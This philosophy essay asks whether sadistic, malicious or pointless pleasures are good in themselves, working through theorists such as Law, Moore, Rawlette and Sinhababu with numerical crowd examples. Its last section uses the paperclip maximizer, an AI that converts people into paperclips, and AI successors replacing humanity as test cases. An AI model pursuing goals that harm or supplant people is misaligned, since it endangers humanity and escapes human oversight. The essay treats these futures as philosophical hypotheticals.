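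But many cruel people think very well of themselves. Scarre considers a racist who believes that people of other races don't deserve good treatment, and whose opinion of himself may even rise when he abuses them. Scarre replies that the racist is wrong about his own happiness, and that if he could imagine other people's lives from the inside, he would discover better ways of relating to them and a deeper respect for himself.

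Upton (2000), in *Scarre on Evil Pleasures*, grants that cruelty might well partly undermine self-respect, but objects that this doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a sadist gains 10 units from the pleasure of watching a torture and loses 4 in self-respect. His net gain is 6, which a utilitarian still has to count against the victim's pain. To rule out such a gain, Scarre needs the loss to be always at least as large as the pleasure. Upton thinks Scarre can guarantee this only by stipulating it, and that a utilitarian has no reason to accept the stipulation.

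Scarre (2001) replied that happiness is different from pleasure, so it isn't a mere stipulation. When sadists enjoy the suffering of beings like themselves, they implicitly insult their own human qualities, and so they can't respect themselves as human beings. Their pleasure is real, but it can't add to their happiness because it demeans them. He would say the same about cruelty to animals, which share our capacity to suffer.

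A hedonist can't use this reply, because if a real pleasure can fail to make someone any happier, and happiness is what matters, then pleasure isn't what matters. It is also unclear whether happiness requires the kind of self-respect Scarre describes. Law's racist may be honest in business, good to his family and kind to animals, and may respect himself for these things. His self-respect may be poorer than a kinder man's, but Law sees no reason to think it is too poor to count as self-respect.

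Law thinks Scarre also confuses the question of which character it is best to have with the question of what benefits someone who has a worse one. A man who likes television might be better off if he liked walking instead, but he still gains something from a good programme.

### Three people near a torture

Law argues mainly from an example in which three people are near a public torture. A good person sees it and is sickened. A sadist watches and enjoys it. Another sadist, who would have enjoyed it just as much, walks past without noticing.

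Law is willing to grant that the good person is the best off, since people with kind dispositions can enjoy many things that sadists can't. But the two sadists have the same disposition and miss the same things. They differ only in that the spectator has had some pleasure. Law concludes that the passer-by is worse off than the spectator, and that sadists therefore benefit, at least in the short term, from enjoying other people's pain. He finds this conclusion "as unavoidable as it is unpalatable".

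The comparison is fairer than most because neither sadist causes the torture or could make it worse. One could object that watching makes the spectator crueller, and so takes him further from the satisfactions of a decent life. Law answers by supposing that both men are already as hardened as they can be, so watching one more torture wouldn't make either of them crueller.

Another objection is that sadists are like addicts, whose brief thrill leads to guilt and self-disgust that outweigh it. There is some evidence for a milder version of this, since Chester and colleagues found that more sadistic participants felt worse after hurting someone. But Law doubts that the objection is true of every sadist, let alone every possible one. Even if it were, it would show only that the bad feelings outweigh the benefit of the pleasure, not that the pleasure has no benefit.

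Piper, in *The Problem of Moral Motivation*, makes the stronger claim that satisfying sadistic desires is always self-destructive, and at least as destructive as suffering harm from someone else. She calls people sadistic only if they enjoy inflicting the suffering themselves, so her claim doesn't cover Law's spectator, whom she would call spiteful. The claim is hard to believe even about torturers. Cruelty may well damage the people who practise it, but a torturer is usually harmed much less than his victim. And a hedonist could count any such damage as an effect of the pleasure, which might still be good in itself.

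### Enjoying the wrong things

Robert Adams's theory of well-being implies that the spectator gains nothing even if he never feels guilty and is already as cruel as he can be. Adams (2002), in *Precis of Finite and Infinite Goods*, describes well-being as "a life characterized by enjoyment of the excellent". By "excellent" he means worthy of love or admiration. He thinks things are excellent because they resemble God, but one could accept his account of well-being without the theology. Nobody's agony is excellent, so on his account enjoying it doesn't add to the spectator's well-being.

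Law calls Adams's view nearly a mirror image of Feldman's desert-adjusted hedonism, because for Adams the good thing is excellent activity, and a person has to enjoy it to benefit.

The theory might exclude the pleasure of a hot bath as well as the pleasure of torturing someone. Adams thinks that physical pleasure is normally enjoyment of healthy life, which is an excellence. This seems rather generous, because if lying in a bath counts as enjoying the excellent, probably every innocent pleasure does, and then "excellent" means little more than "not bad".

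Adams also says that schadenfreude makes our lives less excellent. Law replies that a life of cruel pleasures could be a bad life even if each pleasure made it slightly less bad. Adams's definition applies to a whole life, so it doesn't settle whether the spectator's afternoon was better for him than the passer-by's.

Playford answers Law more directly. He thinks people ought to enjoy what is good, and that when they do, their capacity for pleasure is working as it should. When someone enjoys cruelty, that capacity is malfunctioning by responding to the wrong sort of thing. He concludes that only "virtuous pleasure", meaning pleasure in something intrinsically good, is itself intrinsically good, and that evil pleasure isn't good for us.

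Playford supports this with experiments that Smart also discussed, in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains. The neuroscientist David Linden reports that mothers abandoned their newborn pups to press it. Playford thinks it would be bad for people to live like this for long, and that his theory explains why. Pleasure should guide us towards good things, but in these experiments it led the rats away from them.

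That is a reasonable explanation of what was wrong with the rats' lives. But a malfunction can benefit someone. If a man's nerves fail to register pain during an emergency operation, his capacity for pain is faulty, and he is better off for it. The passer-by's capacity for pleasure is also as faulty as the spectator's, though he had no occasion to use it that afternoon. To show that the spectator gained nothing, Playford needs to assume that pleasure from a faulty capacity is worthless to the person who feels it, which Law denies.

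Law argues that a sadist's pleasure does not feel significantly different from the pleasure of reading a good book or scoring a goal. If those pleasures benefit people, anyone who denies that the sadist's pleasure benefits him should explain why, and Law thinks it begs the question to say only that its source is immoral. This argument may be too quick, because Adams and Playford both deny that how a pleasure feels is all that matters. Still, if two men are equally cruel and equally free of guilt, but one enjoys himself less, it is hard to believe that he is no worse off for it.

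### A large enough crowd

Playford says that a utilitarian will always condemn torture, because the victim's pain will always outweigh the sadists' pleasure. This is very likely if there are only one or two sadists, but it needn't be true of a crowd.

Suppose that the victim loses 1,000 units of well-being and each spectator gains 1. If there are *N* spectators, the total is

*V* = *N* − 1,000.

The net value is zero with 1,000 spectators and positive with any more. Scarre recognized this problem in the Roman games. If it is wrong to throw a man to the lions in front of 50,000 people because his suffering outweighs their pleasure, it might be right in front of a larger crowd.

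A utilitarian can point out that the games have other effects, since people who watch torture for fun may become crueller and treat others worse. If each of the *N* spectators later does 0.5 units of harm to other people as a result, the total is *N* − 0.5*N* − 1,000, or 0.5*N* − 1,000, which is positive only if there are more than 2,000 spectators. In general, if the later harm per spectator is *c*, and *c* is less than 1, there must be more than 1,000 ÷ (1 − *c*) spectators.

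| Later cost to others per spectator | Total is positive with more than |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 spectators |
| 0.5 | 2,000 |
| 0.9 | 10,000 |
| 0.99 | 100,000 |
| 1 or more | No crowd is large enough |

So these side effects move the threshold, but they remove it only if each spectator later does at least as much harm as the pleasure was worth. Spectators in real crowds may do that much harm, but a critic can change the example by supposing that the spectators are already as hardened as Law's two sadists, or that they are watching from their deathbeds. The threshold then goes back to 1,000. Counting pain twice as heavily as pleasure only raises it to 2,000.

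Law thinks the real trouble is that a utilitarian counts even one sadist's pleasure as a good thing. He thinks we imagine large numbers of sadists to make this vivid. The threshold matters less to him, because such examples are too contrived for anyone to worry that utilitarians will often get the wrong answer. His own example is a rape by several men. A utilitarian will condemn it however many there are, but will still count each man's pleasure very slightly in its favour, whereas to us the crime seems worse the more men take part. One reason is surely that more attackers do more harm, but Law also finds it odious to count their pleasure in favour of the crime at all.

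Some of our discomfort about the crowd has nothing to do with cruelty. Suppose that 1,001 people each get 1 unit of pleasure from a firework display, and the organizers know that it will burn a worker badly enough to do him 1,000 units of harm. The total is still positive, but many people would object. In *Conscientious Sadism*, Chappell wonders whether torturing someone for the sake of well-meaning sadists is just an ordinary violation of rights, like one that produces innocent pleasure. If we deal with the crowd by refusing to count cruel pleasure, we will still need another response to the fireworks case.

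### Three ways to resist the total

One way to resist is to deny that the spectators' pleasure has any value. Giving it a low value isn't enough, because if we weight cruel pleasure at 0.1, each spectator contributes 0.1 instead of 1, and a crowd of more than 10,000 still makes the total positive. The weight has to be zero or negative, so this reply means giving up the claim that every pleasure is good.

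Giving sadistic pleasure a negative weight fits the thought that a cheering crowd makes a torture worse. But a commenter on Chappell's post asks what we should do if the only way to stop the sadists' pleasure were to torture another innocent person. If each sadist's pleasure is worth −1 and the additional torture is worth −1,000, the additional torture would be an improvement whenever there are more than 1,000 sadists. The commenter thinks this would be perverse however many there were. Someone who wants a negative weight could avoid this result by capping the total badness of a crowd's pleasure, but a weight of zero avoids it without a cap.

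A hedonist can instead accept that the pleasure is good but deny that it makes the torture right. As Fletcher stresses, hedonism is only a theory of what is good. A hedonist who agrees with Nozick about rights can say that torturing someone for 2,000 spectators is wrong, even though the total is 2,000 − 1,000 = 1,000. The same reply applies to the fireworks case if knowingly burning the worker violates his rights.

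A utilitarian can't say this, because utilitarians think the value of outcomes determines which acts are right. A hedonist who says it still has to call the torture a better outcome than no torture. This is especially awkward when nobody has done anything wrong. Suppose a falling rock traps a climber in front of a webcam, and 2,000 malicious strangers are delighted by his agony. If the numbers are the same as before, the hedonist has to say it is better that the rock hit him than missed. Suppose also that a ranger could free him now or in an hour. His right not to be tortured gives her no reason to hurry, because nobody is torturing him, so the hedonist needs to add a duty to rescue people even when rescuing them makes the outcome worse.

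The economist John Harsanyi remains a utilitarian but excludes sadism from the count. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, he defines well-being by people's preferences instead of their pleasures. He counts the preferences they would have if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned carefully. But he thinks some preferences must be left out even if they pass this test, such as "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice". The spectators then contribute nothing, so the total stays at −1,000 however many there are.

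Harsanyi's reason is that utilitarian morality is based on goodwill towards everyone, and no amount of goodwill towards one person could oblige us to help him hurt another out of malice. He excludes only the hostile part of the sadist's personality from the moral community. He notes that Smart also bases his utilitarianism on benevolence but reaches the opposite conclusion. Harsanyi's reason is convincing when counting a preference would mean helping someone do harm. It is less convincing for Fletcher's dentist, whose patient will suffer just as much whether or not the dentist enjoys it, because we can wish the dentist pleasure without helping him hurt anyone.

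The exclusion also fits badly with the rest of Harsanyi's theory. He thinks we should choose between societies as if we had an equal chance of being anyone in them, with that person's tastes. In a society of 2,000 spectators and one victim, a person would on average gain (2,000 − 1,000) ÷ 2,001, or about 0.5, from the torture. Someone choosing this way would therefore prefer the society with the torture, unless Harsanyi excludes the sadists' preferences beforehand.

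Harsanyi also gives a mathematical argument for utilitarianism, which assumes, among other things, that if somebody prefers A to B, and nobody prefers B to A, then A is morally preferable. He calls this assumption "very weak and hardly objectionable". But Smart's deluded sadist presumably prefers having his delight to not having it, and there is nobody else to disagree. The assumption therefore implies that his delight makes things better, although the exclusion implies that it doesn't count. Harsanyi could apply the assumption only to the preferences that remain after the exclusion. He would then need a rule for which ones to exclude, and he admits that he hasn't found a clear one in the work of Leonard Nelson, a German philosopher who distinguished legitimate from illegitimate interests.

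Some of Chappell's sadists enjoy watching suffering only because of a psychological quirk. Their preference isn't malicious, so Harsanyi would have little reason to exclude it. If he doesn't exclude it, 1,001 of these sadists are enough to make the total positive.

### Good for the sadist but not for the world

Someone persuaded by Law's example of the three people can still refuse to count the spectator's gain. Chappell suggests that sadism may well boost a sadist's welfare, but that this gain has no moral weight. Piper attributes a similar view to Michael Slote, who thinks a sadistic pleasure may be a personal good for a virtuous person yet give that person no reason to act.

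In *Welfarism*, Bramble explains how malicious pleasure could benefit the sadist without making the world better. Welfarism is the view that the value of a world depends entirely on facts about well-being. In its pure form, only people's levels of well-being matter, so anything that benefits someone makes the world better in at least one way. In its impure form, it can also matter what kind of well-being people have and whether they deserve it. An impure welfarist can say that malicious pleasure is good for the person who has it, because it is pleasant, but that it doesn't improve the world, or even makes it worse.

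This combination of views is familiar. Suppose that an embezzler retires to the coast and enjoys himself there for thirty years. Many people would find this galling because he is doing so well, and they would have little to resent if the retirement did him no good. Similarly, people who begrudge the spectator his enjoyable afternoon seem to accept that he benefited from it.

The embezzler's pleasures are innocent in themselves, but they bother us because he doesn't deserve them. *Near Utilitarian Alternatives*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes theories that give less weight to the interests of less deserving people. If you could give an extra happy day to either Gandhi or Hitler, you probably wouldn't feel that you had to choose at random. But Chappell thinks that someone who wants others to suffer, yet behaves well out of duty, could be decent overall, so such a theory might discount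 that person's cruel pleasure very little. To discount cruel pleasure in particular, we have to consider the kind of pleasure it is as well as who has it.

Pure welfarists can reply, much as Fletcher and Conee do, that we are confusing the value of the pleasure with the character of the person. Bramble quotes Irwin Goldstein, who thinks people are bad for feeling malicious pleasure but its benefit to them is still good.

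Pure welfarists also have an objection. Simon Keller, whom Bramble quotes, says that we should hesitate before making some people worse off to uphold a value that is "of no good to anyone". Switching off the crowd's pleasure would make every sadist worse off without helping the victim, who would suffer as before. Chappell is inclined to switch it off anyway. Someone who thinks that cruel pleasure is merely worthless doesn't have to agree with him, but does have to say that it makes no difference to the value of the world whether 2,000 people get a benefit that harms nobody. This is easy to accept when we picture the crowd around the victim, but harder when the 2,000 people are gentle dentists whose patients never notice their pleasure.

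## Reasons for holding that every pleasure is good

Irwin Goldstein, Sharon Hewitt Rawlette and Neil Sinhababu argue that every pleasure is good in itself, including a torturer's. This goes much further than saying that harmless pleasures are good. If a gentle dentist enjoys her work and harms no one, it is hard to see why her enjoyment would not be good. If their arguments for the universal claim are strong enough, we should keep it despite Moore's and Broad's apparent counterexamples.

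### Why we resent malicious pleasure

Goldstein (1979), in *Pleasure, Pain, and Emotion*, holds that pleasure is good by definition. He defines a pleasant experience as one whose quality gives a person some reason to want it. In his view, we want pleasure because it is good, and it would be good even if we didn't want it. He thinks other things, such as knowledge and justice, may also be good in themselves, so he defends the claim that every pleasure is good without claiming that only pleasure is good.

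The definition alone won't persuade Broad. If "pleasant" means "good in quality", Broad can ask whether malicious delight is pleasant in that sense, and the dispute starts again. Goldstein's explanation of why we condemn malice is more interesting. He thinks it is bad to want someone to suffer undeserved misfortune, whether or not one enjoys it. He says it would be evil of him to want his son to die an unnatural death, even if he took no pleasure in the thought. When a malicious man does feel pleasure, there is a further injustice, because he deserves to suffer for his wicked wish but profits from it instead. Goldstein compares him to the people convicted over Watergate, who annoyed the American public by getting off lightly and then making money from their memoirs. We would not resent the profit if it were worthless, so Goldstein concludes that resenting malicious pleasure presupposes that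 the pleasure is good.

This explains Moore's judgment that more delight in the same suffering makes things worse, since the malicious man then gets a larger undeserved benefit. It also explains why we react less strongly to a kind woman whom a drug makes malicious for ten seconds, since she has done nothing to deserve punishment. But to resent the malicious man's pleasure, we need only think it is good *for* him, as the embezzler's happy retirement is good for the embezzler. And a hedonist can't accept the whole explanation, because an injustice that is bad in itself is an evil other than pain.

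Goldstein (1989), in *Pleasure and pain*, calls it an "eternally valid ethical principle" that all pleasure is good in itself. He argues that pleasurableness makes pleasure good, and every pleasure has it. He replies to Broad that malice could be bad because of its pleasantness without the pleasantness being bad, just as a funeral speech can be bad because of its jokes even if the jokes are good. This preserves the universal claim but again conflicts with hedonism, because malice would then be an intrinsic evil.

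### What goodness feels like

Unlike Goldstein, who defines pleasure by its goodness, Rawlette holds in *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts* that to be good in itself simply is to feel good. She imagines a scientist listing all the qualities of human experience. After the colours, sounds and smells, the scientist is left with two qualities and can describe them only as "good" and "bad". Rawlette thinks we get our idea of intrinsic value from these qualities.

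It follows that if a torturer's pleasure feels as good as the pleasure of nursing an injured bird back to health, the two have equal intrinsic value. Rawlette adds a version of the effects reply: the harm done by a disposition to enjoy suffering far outweighs the value of the pleasure. There is no such harm in Smart's universe, so she would have to call the deluded sadist's delight good without qualification. She would also have to call the grass-counter's pleasure as good as an equal pleasure at a concert.

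Rawlette supports her definition by arguing that nobody could coherently call pleasant feelings "intrinsically bad in every way". If someone did, we would suspect that they meant some other feeling. That may be true of pleasant feelings in general, but critics of the universal claim object only to a few of them. Carlsmith, in *Against meta-ethical hedonism*, points out that Rawlette's view makes it incoherent to say that even one particular pleasure isn't good in any way. Hiller prefers to say this about malicious pleasure, and he seems to make sense. He may be contradicting himself without noticing, but Rawlette can't show that just from how the sentence sounds.

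### Twelve servants and a lemon

Sinhababu, in *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, asks which of our moral beliefs we can trust. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. When people disagree about a moral question, at least one of them is wrong.
2. People disagree widely about basic moral questions, so moral error is widespread.
3. Where error is widespread, we should keep only the beliefs that we formed in a reliable way.
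4. We form most moral beliefs by intuition, which has produced most of the errors, so intuition is unreliable.
5. Introspection is a reliable way of finding out what our experiences are like, and through it we learn that pleasure is good.
6. So we should keep the belief that pleasure is good, along with whatever follows from it, and give up our other moral beliefs.

To show how deep the disagreement goes, Sinhababu retells a scene from the end of the *Odyssey* in which Telemachus hangs twelve servant women for being insolent and sleeping with his mother's suitors. Homer treats this as a minor part of a happy ending. For the fifth step, Sinhababu compares pleasure to the experience of looking at a lemon. He thinks we can tell by introspection that pleasure is good, just as we can tell that the experience of yellow is bright. He admits that he occasionally doubts this, but says that eating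 or drinking something tasty convinces him again.

Sinhababu thinks that people who judge some pleasures bad don't do so by introspection. Someone who feels guilty about sex may call sexual pleasure bad because guilt affects their judgment more strongly than introspection does. This plausibly explains many judgments about base pleasures, given how often people have changed their minds about sex. Sinhababu could say the same of Moore's horror at the universe of cruel minds, though people have changed their minds much less about cruelty.

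### The argument from sameness

Rawlette's comparison of the torturer with the person nursing the bird suggests a simple argument:

1. A cruel pleasure can feel exactly as good as an innocent one.
2. What makes a pleasure good in itself is how good it feels.
3. The innocent pleasure is good in itself.
4. So the cruel pleasure is also good in itself, and equally good.

Hardly anyone denies that innocent pleasures are good. If they are good because of how they feel, then a pleasure in cruelty or in something worthless is also good when it feels the same. An opponent has to deny either that such pleasures can feel as good as innocent ones or that the feeling is what makes innocent pleasures good.

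Gloating may feel different from lying in the sun, and Moore thought that cruelty includes a special emotion of its own. But Sinhababu can reply that looking at a lemon also differs from looking at a blue sky, yet both experiences are bright. Two pleasures might similarly differ in many ways and still both feel good. Nelson likewise holds that all pleasures feel fundamentally alike. Even if Feldman is right that they don't, Sinhababu thinks there would be several kinds of felt goodness, none of them bad.

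Resting the case against cruel pleasure on how it feels is also risky. Suppose that for one unusual sadist, gloating feels just like a warm bath. An opponent whose only objection is that cruel and innocent pleasures feel different would have to call this man's gloating good, and few people who object to cruelty would want to do that.

Most critics therefore say that whether a pleasure is good depends on its object as well as on the feeling. If the object isn't part of the pleasure, they have to give up Moore's strict idea of intrinsic value, on which a thing's value depends only on its own nature. They also have to explain why the pleasure of a warm bath is good. If a pleasure is good only when its object is good, the pleasure of the bath may not qualify. If it is enough that the object isn't bad, then the feeling alone seems to make the pleasure of the bath good, and critics must explain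 why it doesn't also make a torturer's pleasure good.

LaGuardia-LoBianco and Bloomfield (2023), in *The Axiology of Pain and Pleasure*, object to theories on which some further condition, such as desert, stops a pleasure from being good. They think such theories can't explain how this happens, because a condition can change or cancel a pleasure's value only if the pleasure already has that value. This seems too quick, since a cruel pleasure might never have had any value to cancel, just as a forged banknote never did.

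LaGuardia-LoBianco and Bloomfield reject the idea that *any* pleasure is good in itself. They think pleasure evolved as a guide and is good only when it leads us to value and pursue good things. One of their examples is an assassin who enjoys the difficulty of a very long shot, as a climber enjoys a hard climb. They think his pleasure makes the killing worse. His pleasure isn't cruel, though. He enjoys the marksmanship and would enjoy it just as much on a rifle range, so those who condemn pleasures for having evil objects may not be able to condemn this one on that ground. Fletcher could say that we dislike what the enjoyment reveals about the assassin, which is that he can treat a killing as sport.

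They also mention, reluctantly, that some people feel involuntary pleasure during a sexual assault, and that this makes the assault worse. Nobody could blame the victim's character for this pleasure, so Fletcher's explanation doesn't apply. But the pleasure can cause terrible shame and confusion, and a hedonist can say that these are what make the assault worse.

It is hard to accept that no pleasure is good in itself. Suppose a dying woman enjoys the sun on her face for her last five minutes. The pleasure can't guide her towards anything, because she has no time left. On LaGuardia-LoBianco and Bloomfield's view, it is hard to see how those minutes are any better than five minutes of feeling nothing.

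### Which judgment should we trust?

A critic can also reverse the argument from sameness. Rawlette starts from the claim that the feeling is good and concludes that the torturer's pleasure is good, but Moore could start from the claim that the torturer's delight is bad and conclude that feeling good isn't enough to make a pleasure good. We have to decide which starting point is more secure.

Sinhababu, in *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, measures how reliable a way of forming beliefs is by the proportion of true beliefs it produces. Let *a* be the reliability of the judgment that the torturer's pleasure is good, and *b* the reliability of the judgment that it isn't. If both answers were equally likely to begin with, and the two judgments go wrong independently, the probability that the pleasure is good is

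*P* = *a*(1 − *b*) ÷ [*a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*b*].

| Reliability of "it is good" (*a*) | Reliability of "it isn't good" (*b*) | Probability that it is good |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 93% |
| 95% | 90% | 68% |
| 95% | 95% | 50% |
| 60% | 95% | 7% |

These figures are only illustrations, but they show what the two sides disagree about. Sinhababu argues for a high *a* and a low *b*. For *a*, he points out that introspection is reliable about experiences of sound and colour, and infers that it is also reliable about pleasure's value. He compares this to Galileo testing his telescope on distant things on earth before turning it on Jupiter. For *b*, he cites the record of moral judgment in general, since people have often approved of slavery and genocide.

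Moore could reply that even if moral judgments are unreliable on average, not all of them are doubtful. Eyesight is reliable in daylight even though it is poor in fog, and the judgment that it is bad to delight in torture might be one of the reliable ones. Sinhababu answers that people can agree because they share a bias. For example, every culture might teach children to look after their elderly parents because parents do the teaching. This is a fair concern, but it doesn't explain what bias would make people condemn delight in torture if there were nothing wrong with it. Smart's story about conditioning is a hedonist's attempt to explain that.

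The more serious doubt is about *a*. Carlsmith grants that we may have unusually direct knowledge of how pleasure feels, and that it feels good. But saying that pleasure feels good describes an experience, while saying that it is good means that there is reason to promote it. Someone who thinks that nothing has any value can accept that pleasure feels good and deny that it is good. Carlsmith imagines that eating bricks is good and pleasure is not. If value is something over and above the natural world, pleasure would still feel exactly as it does now, and introspection would not reveal the difference. Introspection can reveal brightness, by contrast, because brightness is a feature of the experience itself.

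If Carlsmith is right, we need a further intuition to get from "feels good" to "is good", and Moore can claim the same kind of intuition about cruelty. The hedonist then no longer gains an advantage by citing introspection's good record with sounds and colours. If the two intuitions are equally reliable, the probability that the torturer's pleasure is good is 50 per cent.

Rawlette can say that no further argument is needed to get from feeling good to being good in itself, because the two are the same thing by definition. Carlsmith replies that the argument then depends entirely on the definition. We can learn by introspection that the torturer's experience would have the feeling, but not that "good" is a name for it.

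Sinhababu tries to close the gap with a theory of moral feelings. If I feel sad in sympathy with a friend who is sad, my feeling represents hers accurately because it is like hers. He thinks hope and delight represent things in the same way, so delight is accurate when it is about something pleasant, and whatever delight accurately represents is good. A sadist's delight in a victim's agony is therefore inaccurate, because the agony is nothing like delight. Brentano also thought such a feeling was mistaken, and concluded that it was bad. Sinhababu can instead treat the mistake like a false belief, which is usually not morally wrong, and still call the pleasure good. But it isn't clear that feelings represent things by resembling them, since fear of a cliff edge seems accurate even though a cliff edge is nothing like fear.

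### Good for everyone?

Even if introspection does show the sadist that his delight is good, he may learn only that it is good for him. Law accepts that much, and so can anyone who denies that the delight improves the world. Rawlette gives three reasons for thinking that the value of a pleasure or pain gives everyone a reason to act:

- Pain doesn't seem to its sufferer like a reason only for the sufferer. It seems that anyone who could help ought to.
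- Pleasure and pain are only feelings of value. Nothing in them mentions a particular person who must act on them.
- There may be no deep fact that makes someone the same person over time. If the sadist has a reason today to want his own pleasure tomorrow, other people have the same reason to want it.

The appeal to how pain seems is convincing for pain but less so for cruel pleasure. A man with a broken leg feels that passers-by should help him, but a man enjoying someone else's broken leg is less likely to feel that they should help him go on enjoying it. And if a feeling includes no idea of who must act on it, it doesn't include the idea that everyone must.

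The argument from personal identity is better, because it starts from something most people accept about their own future pleasures. If the argument works, the grass-counter's pleasure gives everyone some reason to want it to continue, which is easy to believe. But Moore could deny that a sadist has any reason, even for his own sake, to want cruel pleasures tomorrow. This denial is harder to believe if, as Law argues, those pleasures make the sadist better off.

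### The parallel with pain

When a child wakes up terrified by a nightmare, we know that her terror is bad without knowing what the dream was about. Most people think that an innocent person's pain is bad whatever it is about. The universal claim is that pleasure is likewise good whatever it is about. Anyone who rejects this claim but accepts the one about pain needs to explain why the object matters in one case and not the other.

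Moore's view that pain can improve a wicked state of mind doesn't break the parallel, because he thinks only that the *whole* is better, not that the pain stops being bad. Goldstein similarly points out that a court can punish people with fines or prison, but not with a delicious meal, because a punishment has to be bad for the person punished. So deserved pain can make a situation better while still being bad, and in the same way cruel pleasure could make a situation worse while still being good. Moore's view is also about the wicked, whereas the parallel concerns the innocent.

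Grief is a harder case. In *But What Kind of Badness?*, Hookom (2011) discusses Troy Jollimore's example of Melissa, who can't grieve. When her friend Bob dies, she says she will miss him, but she will soon make new friends and can do without one or two. Jollimore thinks she doesn't understand what losing a friend is, because the pain of grief is part of that understanding. He concludes that we should judge grief as we judge a belief, by whether it fits the facts and not by how it feels. LaGuardia-LoBianco and Bloomfield also deny that grief is bad in itself, and think it would be morally dubious to avoid grieving because it is unpleasant.

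But if a pill could dull a widow's anguish without weakening her love for her husband or her grasp of what she has lost, most people would let her take it. This suggests that the pain is bad even when the grief is fitting. Jollimore might answer that no such pill is possible, because the anguish *is* her grasp of the loss. A defender of the parallel can then use Goldstein's reply about malice and say that grief is fitting because it hurts, but that the pain itself is still bad.

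Hookom objects that this reply replaces the claim that every painful experience is bad in itself with the weaker claim that the painfulness in it is bad in itself. If we treat pleasure the same way, the claim that every pleasure is good becomes the claim that there is something good in the pleasantness of malice. Hurka would agree with this weaker claim, which leaves open whether malice is good.

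A critic might instead reject the parallel and say that pain is bad whatever it is about, but pleasure is good only if its object is suitable. Many people seem to think so. We would give a sadist an anaesthetic for an operation, but we wouldn't feel a duty to give him films of other people's operations to enjoy.

Moore believed that pain alone is a great evil and pleasure alone only a slight good, which could explain why an unfitting object makes a pleasure bad as a whole but a fitting object doesn't make a pain good as a whole. Suppose that a pleasure is worth +2 by itself and a pain −50, and that a fitting object adds 10 and an unfitting one subtracts 10. Malicious pleasure is then worth 2 − 10 = −8 as a whole, and the pain of compassion −50 + 10 = −40. But the pleasure by itself is still worth +2, whatever its object, so a critic who thinks that cruel pleasure isn't good even by itself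 can't explain the difference this way.

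## Future minds that would enjoy pointless or abhorrent ends

Nobody expects to meet a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass, or a sadist who is alone in the universe. Writers on artificial intelligence have a practical reason to think about such cases, because people might one day build enormous numbers of minds whose pleasures could be almost anything. If such minds replaced humanity and happily spent their time on something pointless, would their future be good?

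The usual example is the paperclip maximizer, an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Once it is powerful enough, it turns everything it can reach, including people, into paperclips. The example illustrates that a mind could be extremely intelligent and still want something that people find worthless. An AI whose goals differ from what people want is called unaligned.

According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), the idea of letting AIs succeed humanity has gradually become more popular in recent years, and some of its supporters explicitly oppose tormenting or destroying people. To keep killing out of the example, suppose that the last humans decide not to have children and die peacefully of old age.

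People might still dislike the paperclip makers' future simply because it isn't ours. In Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?*, Scott Alexander imagines us replaced by conscious, individual AIs that care about art and philosophy, and "a residual core of resistance" still bothers him. This resistance can't be an objection to pointless pleasures, because these AIs value worthwhile things. A fair test would therefore compare two sets of artificial successors who feel equal pleasure, one in making paperclips and the other in music and friendship.

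### Do the paperclip makers feel anything?

*Wireheading* means getting pleasure by stimulating the brain directly, as the rats did when they pressed levers. *Might wireheaders turn into paperclippers?*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, asks whether the beings that come after us might have neither positive nor negative value. The author suggests that one could call a paperclip maximizer happy because making paperclips satisfies its reward function, the measure of success that it tries to increase. But then one could also label the two positions of an electrical switch "pleasure" and "pain" and wonder whether to care which way it points. The author concludes that satisfying reward functions isn't enough to make a future good.

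That seems right, but it isn't an objection to the claim that every pleasure is good. On a felt-quality theory, the switch has no pleasure because it has no feelings. On Heathwood's theory, it has none because it has no experience that it wants to be having. Cases like this are harder for Feldman's theory, since his attitudinal pleasures needn't feel like anything in particular. If a machine could be pleased *that there are a million paperclips* without feeling anything, he might have to count its state as a pleasure.

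It is unclear whether artificial minds could feel pleasure at all. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that some existing AI systems that use language models and can plan already have wellbeing, though it doesn't claim to show this conclusively. In the survey *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), at least one expert thought that pleasant and unpleasant experiences were unlikely in artificial neural networks but very likely in emulations of whole brains. The Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen, in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, suggests that AIs might be conscious but never feel good or bad. He thinks such beings might still deserve moral consideration if they had sophisticated desires. They wouldn't help settle whether every pleasure is good in itself, because they would feel none.

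So we have to stipulate that the paperclip makers feel pleasure, which is surprisingly easy to forget because people who picture a galaxy full of paperclips tend to picture silent machinery. We can compare two civilizations that run the same factories and make the same number of paperclips, except that the minds in one enjoy every minute and the minds in the other feel nothing. The first seems better, just as a Sisyphus who enjoys rolling his stone seems better off than one who feels nothing. This supports the universal claim, at least for trivial pleasures.

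This leaves open how good the happier civilization is. Some AI safety researchers rank both kinds of civilization in the same range of value, no worse than an empty universe but worse than a future full of fairly happy human lives. A hedonist can't accept that as a general rule, because on hedonism a future of paperclip makers ranks near the top if they enjoy themselves enough.

### Two futures compared

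Suppose the paperclip makers' future would contain 1,000 units of pleasure, while a future in which humanity continued instead would contain 300, all from worthwhile things such as friendship and music. Neither future contains any pain. The table also includes successors who enjoy the thought of others' suffering. For them it uses the formula *p* − *kp*, which subtracts *k* units of value for each unit of delight in something evil.

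| What the successors enjoy | How their pleasure counts | Value of their future | Compared with the human future (300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making paperclips | In full | 1,000 | Better by 700 |
| Making paperclips | At a weight of 0.3 | 300 | Equally good |
| Making paperclips | At a weight of 0 | 0 | Worse by 300 |
| Others' suffering | *k* = 0.5 | 500 | Better by 200 |
| Others' suffering | *k* = 1.5 | −500 | Worse by 800 |

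The figures for cruel successors leave out the victims. If real victims suffer 600 units of pain, and pain counts as much as pleasure, the totals fall to −100 and −1,100.

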